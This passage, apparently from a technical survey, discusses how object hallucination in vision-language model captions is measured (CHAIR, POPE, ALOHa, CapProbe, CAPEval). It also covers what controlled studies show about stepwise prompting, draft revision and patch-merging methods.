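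Accuracy does not distinguish omissions (wrong "no" answers) from inventions (wrong "yes" answers). *Two Causes, Not One* counted them separately for LLaVA-1.5 with visual contrastive decoding, which adjusts each word by comparing the model's output for the real image with its output for a distorted copy. The method reduced omissions but clearly increased inventions, especially on the adversarial split.

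A yes-or-no test and a free description can also give different results for the same model. A question about a fork supplies the word "fork", whereas a captioning model has to mention the fork unprompted. Earlier sentences in a caption can also lead to errors in later ones, which can't happen in a one-word answer. LLaVA answered yes for nearly every absent object, but it put false objects in its captions far less often than those answers would suggest.

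Li and colleagues did compare answers with captions for the models with the most balanced answers. None of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP had denied appeared in its captions, and only 5 of 1,445 did for MiniGPT-4. Both models were early ones, and InstructBLIP's captions were probably too short to contradict many of its answers. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a wider gap in its comparison tables. RLAIF-V, a training method for reducing hallucination, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with a hallucination from 52.7% to 7.8% on a test of free description, but accuracy on the question-answering benchmark HallusionBench fell from 46.9% to 35.4%. A good score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the other.

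### Objects off the list and labels that are missing

CHAIR can only detect invented objects from the 80 COCO categories, so it doesn't count an invented nun or loaf of bread. It also misses wrong colours, counts and positions, as well as unsupported guesses about someone's mood.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO photographs and then inspected the captions that CHAIR had marked as hallucinated. More than 55% of the marked hallucinations were false alarms. Some were parsing errors, in which CHAIR counted a seat for passengers as a passenger, orange juice as an orange, and a statement that there were no cars as a car. In other cases the object was in the photograph but missing from the annotations, as with the keyboard of a laptop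 or a small traffic light.

If more than half of the flags are wrong, a CHAIR-I of 13% would fall to about 6%. But the inspection covered only flagged objects, not the errors that CHAIR misses, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the published one. The parsing errors are a particular concern for step-by-step prompts, because a model reasoning about a scene may well write that it sees no car. POPE also depends on its labels. When Li and colleagues replaced the human labels with those of a segmentation tool, MiniGPT-4's adversarial F1 fell from 71.4% to 62.7%.

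Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, replaced the fixed list with a language model. Their procedure has three stages:

1. ChatGPT extracts the visible objects from the model's caption and from the human captions, together with attributes such as "purple shirt". An object detector adds whatever it finds in the image.
2. The program makes allowances. A plain "shirt" is acceptable where the human captions say "white shirt", but "purple shirt" is not. It drops objects that the caption mentions only as possibilities, and for "a fork or knife" it accepts either.
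3. Another model turns each object's name into a vector. The program pairs the caption's objects with the recorded ones so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, from 0 to 1.

ALOHa gives a caption the lowest of its objects' scores. If a caption mentions a bowl (0.95), a table (0.9) and a black cat (0.2), it scores 0.2, and the cat is the likely hallucination. The penalty is smaller when the wrong object resembles the right one, so calling a dog a wolf loses fewer points than calling it a potato. This leniency can hide hallucinations, as in one example where ALOHa gave a high score to an invented electric guitar because the human captions mentioned an acoustic one.

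On 400 captions labelled by experts, ALOHa correctly identified a false object in 20.3% of the captions with errors, against 6.7% for CHAIR. Both figures are low, partly because the captions also contain wrong verbs and relations, which neither measure covers. On captions made by swapping one COCO object for another, CHAIR scored 79.0% and ALOHa 40.0%. When the swapped objects came from outside the COCO list, CHAIR scored 14.4% and ALOHa 45.2%. CHAIR is therefore the better choice for COCO objects in simple captions, and ALOHa for anything broader. However, ALOHa needs human captions, and its scores can change whenever the company behind its language model updates the model.

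### Counting what the caption leaves out

CHAIR does not penalize captions for omitting objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to omissions than to invented objects. The simplest correction is to report recall alongside precision. For captions, precision is the share of mentioned objects that are in the picture, which is 100% minus CHAIR-I, and recall is the share of the objects listed for the picture that the caption mentions. In the worked example, stopping the captions early raises precision from 84% to 94% but lowers recall from 70% to 53%. F1 falls from 76% to 68%, so the shorter captions score worse on F1 even though they score better on CHAIR-I.

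According to *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026), most existing methods for reducing hallucination raise precision but noticeably lower recall. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, finds the same pattern in earlier research and concludes that a model can raise recall by writing more, or precision by writing less. F1 combines the two scores, which makes this harder, but it treats an invented object and an omitted one as equally bad, and many readers of captions would not.

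Feng and colleagues tried to measure precision and recall without any labelled list of objects. They cut the image into regions and the caption into sentences, and turned each piece into a vector with CLIP, the text-and-image matching model. Let $a$ be the vector of an image region and $B_k$ the vectors of the $k$ sentences most similar to it. The researchers find the weighted sum of those sentences that comes closest to the region, and compute

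$$\text{share of } a \text{ explained} = \frac{\lVert B_k\,\omega^* \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

where $\omega^*$ stands for the best weights. Averaged over all regions, this gives CLIP-Recall. Swapping the roles of regions and sentences gives CLIP-Precision.

The idea is attractive because a sentence about an unlabelled traffic light can still match the region that contains it, but the scores are hard to interpret. LLaVA-1.5 had a CLIP-Precision of 28.3, which does not mean that 28% of its sentences were true. Raising $k$ from 3 to 10 moved that score to 29.9, a far bigger change than any decoding method produced. People also still have to mark the regions.

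### Model judges as graders and as readers

A model judge can catch errors that object lists don't cover. The most direct method is to have the judge score the caption. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* uses GPT-4o to score captions from 0 to 10 for correctness and again for detail, with penalties for false objects, colours and positions. In MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, GPT-4o rates each response from 0 to 6.

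Grading each sentence separately gives a finer result. A common version gives GPT-4 detailed human annotations of the image and has it label each sentence as hallucinated or not. The score is the share of hallucinated sentences, which rises less automatically with length than CHAIR-S does. But the judge may label a true sentence as hallucinated if it mentions something the annotators missed, such as a traffic light.

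Peng and colleagues also work at the level of sentences, but they use object detectors instead of a judge. They run two detectors to check for every object that a sentence mentions. An object counts as hallucinated if neither detector finds it and as real if both do, and they set aside objects on which the detectors disagree. This reduces false alarms but leaves the hardest objects out of the count.

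Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, list weaknesses of judges that score captions. The scores depend on the wording of the instructions and are hard to reproduce, and judges tend to favour longer, more fluent text whether or not it is accurate. The reference captions are often written by similar models, which makes the procedure circular. Step-by-step captions tend to be longer and better organised, so they could score higher without being more accurate.

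For this reason, many recent benchmarks give the judge only the caption and have it answer factual questions about the image. If the caption says that the umbrella is black, the judge can answer a question about the umbrella's colour, and the benchmark checks the answer against a fixed key.

### The caption benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Several benchmarks of detailed captions are now in use, and those used for testing in *CycleCap* (2026) are typical. CompreCap has 560 annotated images and checks objects, attributes and relations. CAPability scores separate aspects, such as object counts, camera angle and visible text. In CapsBench, a judge answers yes-or-no questions about 200 images using only the captions. Among newer benchmarks, *HalDec-Bench* (2026) tests programs that detect hallucinations in captions, and *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) covers locating them in long captions.

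CapProbe is one of the most thorough. Its makers divided 346 images into regions, backgrounds included, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to write 25,650 multiple-choice questions about them, roughly 74 per image. Three annotators spent 200 hours checking the questions. Each model under test then describes every image, and Qwen3-32B answers the questions from the description, with the option of saying that the caption does not contain the answer. Coverage is the share of questions that the judge answers at all, and effective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right:

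$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{effective accuracy}$$

The table gives results for seven of the 13 models. The last column is coverage minus overall accuracy.

| Model | Tokens per caption | Coverage | Effective accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 3.9% |
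| Qwen3-VL-8B | 409 | 59.4% | 92.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 409 | 66.3% | 93.3% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 67.7% | 93.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% | 5.0% |

The models' captions vary widely in coverage, meaning how many of the questions the judge can answer from them, but the judge's answers are right at nearly the same rate for every model. Caption length explains only part of the difference in coverage. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-397B wrote captions of the same average length, but the judge could answer about seven percentage points more of the questions from the larger model's captions. All the models did worst on counts, camera features and attributes. Gemini's first place should be treated with some caution because Gemini also helped write the questions.

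Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, use a checklist that comes from people. Annotators wrote long captions for 300 images, and the researchers broke these into single facts. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marks each fact as correct in the model's caption, wrong or not mentioned. With $r$, $w$ and $m$ for the numbers of right, wrong and missing facts,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{r + w}{r + w + m} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + w}$$

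If a caption gets 10 of 20 facts right and 2 wrong and omits the other 8, its coverage is 60% (12 of 20) and its precision is 83% (10 of 12). Among the open models, coverage ranged from 41.2% to 68.5% and precision from 45.1% to 86.1%, and models with high coverage were not consistently better or worse on precision. The spread in precision is much wider than CapProbe found, probably because the models, images and judges all differ.

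Both benchmarks can miss invented objects because their questions and facts come from what is in the picture. If a caption describes the café umbrella perfectly and then adds a sleeping dog, no item on the checklist covers the dog, so the invention usually does not lower the score. "Precision" in CAPEval means something different from precision under CHAIR, which counts every false object on its list. Even the negative questions in DLC-Bench cover only the inventions that its makers thought of. A study that used CapProbe alone could conclude that a step-by-step prompt improved captions even if the prompt also added invented objects.

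There is little evidence on how well automatic measures of hallucination agree with human raters. On the expert-labelled captions from *ALOHa*, the ALOHa metric detected hallucinated captions with an average precision of 48.6 out of 100 and CHAIR with 36.9, compared with 33.8 for a baseline that gives every caption the same label. For judges that give scores, the best figures come from text chat, where *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that correcting one such benchmark for answer length raised its agreement with human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. In CapProbe, people checked the questions, but a language model reads the captions, and Huang and colleagues call effective accuracy a judge-dependent proxy. Such scores are more trustworthy for ranking models under one judge than as absolute error rates.

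Liu and colleagues tested their scores differently, by checking whether captions with high scores make good training data. They trained vision-language models and image generators on captions from ten captioners, keeping everything else the same. Coverage predicted how well the vision-language models did on general understanding, and precision predicted the quality of the generated images. Precision seemed to matter more for the hallucination tests, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.124).

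### Does more detail mean more hallucination?

CHAIR-S, the share of captions that name at least one false object, rises as captions name more objects, even if the error rate per object stays the same. If 5% of the objects a model names are false, independently of each other, then 23% of captions with 5 objects contain an error, and so do 54% of captions with 15. Researchers disagree about whether the error rate per object also rises in more detailed captions.

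Peng and colleagues found that real objects became rarer and hallucinated objects became more common towards the end of the captions they analysed. When they removed the hallucinated objects from the second sentence, the later sentences contained fewer hallucinations and more real objects. This fits the account that an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites research in which models relied more on their own text and less on the image as their captions grew.

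Feng and colleagues argue that the evidence overstates the problem. CHAIR's false alarms are most common in detailed captions, which mention more things that the annotators overlooked. They also found that models describe smaller and smaller objects as a caption goes on, so an object near the end may be wrong because it is hard to see rather than because it comes late. They accept that earlier text can mislead a model. LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in one scene, but four when the researchers hid the sentence it had already written.

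To show that captions can be more detailed without being less accurate, the researchers had models generate separate facts about the image in parallel, so that no fact could influence another, and then combine them into a caption. For LLaVA-1.5, CLIP-Recall rose from 25.5 to 25.8 and CLIP-Precision from 28.3 to 28.4. For MiniGPT-4, recall rose from 25.3 to 26.2, but precision fell from 25.8 to 25.7. These changes are too small to settle whether added detail reduces accuracy, particularly on a scale the researchers devised.

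*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) suggests that hallucination depends on what the text contains as well as how long it is. The researchers used prompts of four sentences each and varied how many of the sentences gave information about the image. The model hallucinated more when the content was incomplete.

The figures from Xing and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many of the objects added in longer captions were false. From the short captions to the long ones, recall rose by 14 points and CHAIR-I doubled. If both scores counted each object once, about 35% of the added objects were false, compared with 6% of the objects in the short captions. Even if 55% of CHAIR's flags were wrong, about 16% of the added objects would still be false. For that generation of models, the error rate probably rose with detail, but by much less than the raw scores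 suggest.

Newer models look better on this point. In the CapProbe results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions contained answers to twice as many questions as GPT-4o's, while effective accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. But wrong answers rose from 2.0% to 5.0% of all questions, and the test would miss most invented objects. Gemini's longer caption is better for a reader who needs a specific fact, but someone who needs a caption with no errors may prefer GPT-4o's shorter one.

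## Controlled comparisons of captions written with and without steps

Researchers can isolate the effect of the steps by having a model caption the same photographs twice, once directly and once in steps, and counting the errors in each set. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) did this with six open models and 5,000 COCO photographs. The paper used the stepwise captions only as a baseline for LURE, its method for correcting captions, but it gives scores for every model.

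### Listing the objects first

For the stepwise version, the researchers first asked each model to "list the main objects in the picture", as names separated by commas. They then wrote "Describe this image", with the model's list still in the conversation. The models also described each photograph without a list. The ordinary version used sampling, which picks each word at random according to its probability, and the greedy version always took the most probable word. The table gives the scores in per cent, and lower is better.

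| Model | CHAIR-S, direct | CHAIR-S, list first | CHAIR-S, greedy | CHAIR-I, direct | CHAIR-I, list first | CHAIR-I, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 25.1 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA | 54.0 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 58.8 | 43.3 | 55.9 | 13.7 | 9.4 | 13.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.2 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 16.5 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
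| InstructBLIP | 40.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The list lowered CHAIR-S, the share of captions that mention an object that is not in the image, in five of the six models and raised it by almost 5 points in the sixth, MiniGPT-4. The drops range from 4 to 16 points, and the standard error of each figure is at most 0.7 points, so chance does not explain them.

CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are false, hardly changed on average, from 11.3% without the list to 11.1% with it, because a large rise in MultiModal-GPT cancelled most of the gains in the other models. In that model, the share of captions containing a false object fell even as CHAIR-I rose. If its direct captions named eight objects each, a hundred of them would contain 88 false objects, spread over about 57 captions, or roughly 1.6 in each faulty one. If the faulty stepwise captions also contained 1.6 false objects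 each, the model must have named only about 4.3 objects per caption, roughly half as many as before. If it still named eight, each faulty caption must have contained nearly three false ones.

Caption lengths would help decide between these explanations. The paper's appendix gives average lengths for the direct captions, from 63 for MultiModal-GPT to 110 for mPLUG-Owl, and for the captions that LURE corrected. It gives none for the stepwise captions. If the stepwise captions were shorter than the direct ones, some of the fall in CHAIR-S may come from length alone.

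Greedy decoding, which needs no extra text, had a lower CHAIR-S than the list in three models, though by only 0.2 points in InstructBLIP. Its average CHAIR-I was 9.9%. Zhou and colleagues did not report scores for a list combined with greedy decoding, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up. Another baseline replaced the list with a short caption from BLIP-2. This lowered both scores in all six models, and the average CHAIR-I fell to 8.7%. Unlike the list, this caption came from a different model and could add information.

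Other automatic measures show gains for different sets of models. BLEU-1, roughly the share of a caption's words that also occur in reference captions, fell with the list in every model except MiniGPT-4, the one model whose CHAIR-S got worse. The CLIP score, which measures how well a caption matches its picture, rose in every model except LLaVA.

Several native speakers also marked every object mentioned in each description, not just those in COCO's 80 categories, and noted which were not in the picture. The researchers used these marks to rank five versions of each description from 1 (least hallucination) to 5. The stepwise version ranked better than the direct one in five of the six models, by a large margin in InstructBLIP (2.21 against 4.77) and a small one in MiniGPT-4 (2.83 against 3.10). MultiModal-GPT's stepwise captions ranked worse than its direct ones (4.07 against 3.25), which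 agrees with its CHAIR-I score but not its CHAIR-S score. GPT-3.5 also ranked the captions, using COCO's captions and object boxes as a reference, and its preference between stepwise and direct captions matched the human rankings for all six models.

The human ranking for MiniGPT-4 contradicts both of its CHAIR scores. The difference in rank is small, and CHAIR's false alarms and the small number of objects it covers could explain the contradiction. The raters did not see the greedy captions, so there is no human evidence that the list works better than simply changing the decoding method. The ranking also does not measure completeness, which favours less detailed captions.

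### When the list is wrong

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the stepwise baseline suffers from error propagation, since a mistake in the list can mislead the description that follows. A small calculation shows what this account requires. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the model lists eight objects, a share $\ell$ of them false, and that the description repeats all the true ones. It repeats each false one with probability $r$, and each repeated one brings in $s$ further false objects on average, as a false fork might bring in a knife. Then

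$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{8\,\ell\, r\,(1+s)}{8\,(1-\ell) + 8\,\ell\, r\,(1+s)}$$

Let $s$ be 0.25, and let the same model's direct captions have a CHAIR-I of 10%.

| False objects in the list | Description repeats 90% of them | Description repeats 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| 15% | 16.6% | 9.9% |

A caption has a higher error rate than the list it is based on only if $r(1+s)$ is greater than 1, meaning that false items lead the model to add others faster than it discards them. Otherwise, the caption can be less accurate than a direct caption only if the list is too. With 90% repetition, a list with about 16% false objects would produce MultiModal-GPT's CHAIR-I of 17.5%, and a list with about 8% would produce MiniGPT-4's 9.4%. Both rates are plausible, especially for MultiModal-GPT, whose constant "yes" answers on POPE suggest that it may also have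 listed objects freely.

The account is therefore plausible, but the paper does not test it. A test would count the false objects in the lists and check how many reappear in the descriptions. The account also has to fit the models that improved. Their lists would have to be more accurate than their direct captions, or their descriptions would have to leave out many of the false objects in the lists.

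### Where false objects appear in a caption

LURE itself grew out of an analysis that links false objects to co-occurrence, uncertainty and late position. For co-occurrence, the researchers score each pair made up of a false object and another object in the same caption:

$$\frac{\text{captions that mention both}}{\text{captions that mention the one} + \text{captions that mention the other}}$$

If 300 captions mention a fork, 500 mention a plate and 200 mention both, the pair scores 200/800, or 0.25. A caption's score is the sum over all such pairs. Among MiniGPT-4's captions for 5,000 photographs, those with false objects had higher scores than those without. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published formula always gives a caption without false objects a score of zero.

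The evidence on uncertainty is clearer. Across 200 photographs with hand-labelled captions, false objects clustered at high uncertainty, defined as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the object's word when it wrote it. A word at 90% scores about 0.1 and a word at 15% about 1.9. In one example, MiniGPT-4 described a window in a room that had none. At that point it gave "window" a probability of 15%, compared with 17% for "book" and 13% for "child".

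False objects were also more common towards the end of the text. In the later part of the captions, between 23% (MiniGPT-4) and 44% (LLaMA-Adapter) of the objects were false, while the models' overall CHAIR-I was between 7% and 17%. The two sets of figures come from different photographs, so the comparison is only approximate. The researchers found the same pattern in short descriptions, and warn that combining several of them may not produce a better caption.

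Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, found an even steeper rise. In 100 captions from LLaVA-1.5, the hallucination rate was about ten times higher after the first fifth of the text than within it. They also compared the model's predictions with and without the image to measure how much the image mattered at each word. The difference was large for objects named early and dropped sharply after the first fifth. Part of the rise in errors may instead occur because models tend to leave small objects until late in a caption, as Feng and colleagues observed.

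These findings suggest that a list might help because the model names the main objects at the start of its output, when errors are rarest. But the description then goes beyond the listed objects, and the list does not prevent errors in those later additions.

### Checking a draft instead of planning it

LURE puts the extra step after the description. To train the corrector, called a revisor, the researchers had GPT-3.5 add plausible objects that were not in the pictures to 5,000 accurate descriptions. They also replaced uncertain objects and objects near the end of the descriptions with a placeholder meaning "I don't know". They then trained a copy of MiniGPT-4 to recover the accurate description from the altered one and the picture, which took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. When LURE is used, a captioning model writes a draft, the system replaces uncertain and late objects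 with the placeholder, and the revisor uses the picture to fill in or remove each placeholder.

The revised captions had the lowest CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I of all the methods for every model, averaging 24.0% and 6.1%, against 44.0% and 11.1% for the list. They contained 56% fewer false objects on average and only 1.6% fewer correct ones. They were also 1% to 16% shorter, far too little to explain the difference. When the researchers trained MiniGPT-4 on the same data to write better captions directly, its CHAIR-S rose from 26.8% to 31.0%, while the revisor lowered it to 19.7%. So the improvement came from the separate checking step rather than from the extra training data alone. The revisor also reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucination from 58% to 24% on 200 hand-labelled pictures from ImageNet.

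Liu and colleagues wanted a way to check a draft caption for false objects that needs no training and that the draft cannot influence. They give the model the picture without the caption and the instruction "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase". They then take the probability the model assigns to each object in the draft as a reply, and treat a low probability as a sign that the object is not there. This separated real from false objects better than the probabilities from the caption did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.69. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

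The researchers used the check in two ways. In selection, the model writes ten captions and the system keeps the one whose objects have the highest average probability. In rewriting, the model writes three captions, the system deletes every sentence with a doubtful object, and the model combines the remaining sentences. They tested both on 500 COCO photographs.

| Model and method | Length | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 |
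|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, direct | 100.6 | 50.0% | 15.4% | 75.1 |
| The same, selection | 98.2 | 28.8% | 7.3% | 76.7 |
| The same, rewriting | 115.2 | 22.8% | 5.3% | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | 175.3 | 35.6% | 9.9% | 74.4 |
| The same, selection | 172.8 | 16.6% | 4.1% | 72.7 |
| The same, rewriting | 156.9 | 8.4% | 3.1% | 70.6 |

Rewriting made LLaVA's captions longer and still cut its CHAIR-S by more than half, so shorter captions cannot explain the gain. Results were more mixed for Qwen2.5-VL, the newer model. Its false objects became rarer but its F1 fell, which means that its captions left out more of what was visible. LLaVA's captions also became less complete as the number of captions to choose from rose from one to ten, with the share of visible objects mentioned falling from 77.1% to 70.4%.

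### Describing patches and merging them

The method in *Patch Matters* uses steps mainly to add detail. It works in five stages:

1. The system divides the picture into four quadrants and adjusts their edges with an object detector, to avoid cutting objects in half. A fifth patch covers the main objects, which the system finds by comparing a short BLIP-2 caption with the detected objects.
2. The vision-language model describes each patch several times, with some randomness.
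3. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that does not receive the picture, sorts the sentences into those that agree across the descriptions, those that contradict each other and those that occur only once.
4. The system keeps the sentences that agree. BLIP-2 scores how well each of the others matches the patch, and the system drops those that score too low.
5. Llama merges the surviving material into patch descriptions, combines patches that overlap, and uses the result to correct and extend a caption of the whole picture.

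The researchers tested the method on 200 COCO photographs. They also tested it without the filter in stages 3 and 4, and compared it with PoCa, an earlier method that merges descriptions of equal quadrants.

| Method | GPT-4o, CHAIR-S | GPT-4o, CHAIR-I | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct caption | 11.2% | 5.6% | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| PoCa | 18.3% | 7.6% | 55.5% | 27.5% |
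| *Patch Matters* without the filter | 30.2% | 8.5% | 81.7% | 23.9% |
| *Patch Matters* | 8.4% | 4.3% | 49.5% | 15.3% |

Describing the parts and merging the results without the filter made hallucination much worse, nearly tripling the share of GPT-4o's captions with a false object. The filter removed the added errors and a few more. The full method improved CHAIR-S by about three points over direct captions in both models, which is only about six captions on 200 photographs. That gain could be noise, but the harm from unfiltered merging is larger than chance would plausibly explain.

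The method's longer captions count in its favour. With LLaVA-1.6 they averaged 222 words, against 128 for direct captions, and the extra words also added some true detail. In another test, a text-only language model answered questions about pictures from their captions alone, and the method's captions raised its accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. That is a modest gain for 7 seconds of computing per picture, compared with 0.55 seconds for a direct caption.

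The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, also show that some measures detect hallucination badly. For LLaVA-1.6, on half of the test set, removing the filter lowered METEOR, a score for overlap with reference captions that allows for synonyms, only from 20.7 to 20.2. It slightly raised BLEU-4, which is based on matching runs of four words. Merging the patches in stages mattered far more on these measures, since merging them all at once cut METEOR to 12.8. A researcher who looked only at these measures could easily conclude that the filter was optional.

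The filter can also fail, because it accepts sentences that agree without checking them against the picture. The same model writes all the descriptions of a patch, so if it makes the same mistake every time, the false object goes into the caption. Liu and colleagues' method would at least query the object separately, although the same model might be wrong again.

### Instructions that ask for care

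Some of the benefit of a stepwise prompt might come from wording that asks the model to be careful, rather than from the intermediate text the model writes. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* provides a comparison without intermediate text. The researchers wrote eleven short instructions, such as "Please don't hallucinate the objects in the image", and put a randomly chosen one before each request to InstructBLIP for a detailed caption.

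The instructions reduced CHAIR-S from 59.1% to 45.1% and CHAIR-I from 25.8% to 20.9%. They also reduced coverage, the share of visible objects that the caption mentions, from 71.3% to 63.1%. F1, which combines precision and coverage, fell from 72.7 to 70.2, so the captions became more cautious but not better overall. Some of the instructions ask for this caution, including one that tells the model to leave out peripheral elements. The paper gives only the average over all eleven instructions, so its results don't show which ones helped.

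The same paper's results table makes chain-of-thought prompting look far more effective than it was. It lists a CHAIR-I of 7.8% for the method, a few rows below an InstructBLIP baseline of 25.8%, which suggests that listing the objects removed more than two thirds of the errors. But the researchers copied the 7.8% from the LURE paper, where InstructBLIP scored 8.2% without steps, so the real change was 0.4 points.

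The paper's main method uses reinforcement learning to learn a prefix made of vectors instead of words. With a reward based only on CHAIR, the model learned to describe very little, and coverage fell to 20.6%. With a reward based on F1, CHAIR-I fell to 6.8% and coverage stayed at 70.2%. A prompt that does well on CHAIR alone may also do so by making the model describe very little.

### Steps that the reader never sees

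Some methods described as chains of thought for captioning produce no intermediate text in use. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *A Chain-of-Thought Subspace Meta-Learning for Few-shot Image Captioning*, built a captioner for cases with very little training data by connecting CLIP's vision encoder to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They divide the task into finding the subject, then the object of the action, then a sentence with a verb that joins them:

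$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{sub} \mid x)\; p(\text{obj} \mid \text{sub}, x)\; p(y \mid \text{obj}, \text{sub}, x)$$

where $x$ is the image and $y$ the caption. Strictly, the right-hand side is the probability of the subject, the object and the caption together. The probability of the caption alone would require a sum over every possible subject and object. In the actual model each step is a learned vector or a few of them, so nobody can read the chain or correct it.

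The chain helped most when the model had to adapt to only two kinds of object. With one captioned example of each, it scored 63.8 CIDEr on COCO, compared with 45.5 for a single-step version. With five kinds of object and one example of each, it scored 65.1, below the single-step version's 69.4. In the ablation, about half of the gain in BLEU-1 (27.6 to 29.7) came from the subject and object steps, and the rest came from training each step's parameters separately.

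None of the paper's scores measures hallucination, although one of its example captions seems to name the wrong object. The model wrote that a man was holding a bottle of wine, while a person had captioned the same photograph as a man cheering a friend with beers. The model made this apparent error even though it found a subject and an object and joined them with a verb, as intended.

*Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses written steps only during training. The model drafts a caption, and the system searches a large collection of captioned pictures twice, once with the image and once with the draft. It uses sentences that recur among the captions of similar images as suggestions for what to include. It treats content found only in the draft's results as a likely hallucination and content found only in the image's results as a likely omission. The model rewrites its draft with this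 advice, and reinforcement learning then trains it to write the improved caption straight from the image in one pass.

With Qwen2-VL-7B and the best of three reward functions, adding the advice to the reinforcement learning raised F1 for objects from 75.8 to 78.2 and accuracy on questions about relations between objects from 38.7% to 44.2%. Advice on what to include and advice on errors each helped separately, and the advice on errors helped more. But F1 combines omissions and inventions, so the F1 gain does not show whether the captions contained fewer false objects or more true ones.

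The advice could also encourage hallucination. Similar-looking pictures tend to contain the same things, so a search for pictures like a plate of food may well suggest a fork that isn't there. Zhou and colleagues warn about this co-occurrence error, though here the suggestion comes from a database instead of the model's own language prior. The rise in F1 suggests that the useful advice outweighed the misleading advice on average. It does not show that a user would get better captions by asking for steps, because the trained model no longer writes them.

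None of these studies compares captions from a 2025 or 2026 model with its thinking mode on and off. A clean test would use the same weights, photographs and decoding in both conditions, score only the final caption, and control for its length.

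## Question-answering tests in which the model describes first

In these question-answering tests, the model describes the image before answering, and researchers score the answer. Each question has a fixed correct answer, so the score avoids the problems of CHAIR's object list and of matching caption lengths. But researchers usually don't check the description itself. The vision-language models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025.

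### Matching captions to pictures

Winoground has 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "the coffee is poured before it is ground" and "it is ground before the coffee is poured", so a model cannot tell them apart by recognising the objects alone. The text score is the share of examples in which the model picks the right caption for both pictures, and guessing would score 25%. The image score is the share in which it picks the right picture for both captions. The group score requires all four choices to be right.

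In *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave these choices to GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input. For the stepwise version, they added two sentences to the question: "First, describe the image information relevant to the question. Then, provide your answer."

| Score | GPT-4V, direct | GPT-4V, describe first | People |
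|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 69.25% | 75.25% | 89.50% |
| Image | 46.25% | 68.75% | 88.50% |
| Group | 39.25% | 58.75% | 85.50% |

The group score rose by 78 examples out of 400, far more than chance would explain. Most of the gain came from the image score. The researchers suspect that the direct image score was low because the prompt contained two pictures, and describing each picture in turn may have helped the model keep them apart.

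In one text example, GPT-4V had to choose between the captions "water is on and under a vessel" and "a vessel is on and under water" for a picture of a cruise ship. It chose the wrong one when answering directly. With the longer prompt, it first described a swimming pool on the deck and the sea around the ship, and then chose correctly.

Two weaker open models also gained on the text score, LLaVA from 25.0% to 33.5% and InstructBLIP from 17.5% to 31.5%. InstructBLIP's direct score was worse than guessing. A model that tends to choose the same option for both pictures will score that badly, so the steps may have helped InstructBLIP partly by making it do this less often.

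Wu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V sometimes wrote a correct description and then gave the wrong answer, so they split the task into two turns, one for the description and one for the answer. To find out how much information the description contained, they also gave it to GPT-4 without the picture. The table shows the scores from this text-only test.

| Model in the second turn | Asked only for the answer | Asked to analyse both captions first |
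|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, description only | 72.25% | 78.75% |
| GPT-4V, description and picture | 79.50% | 80.00% |

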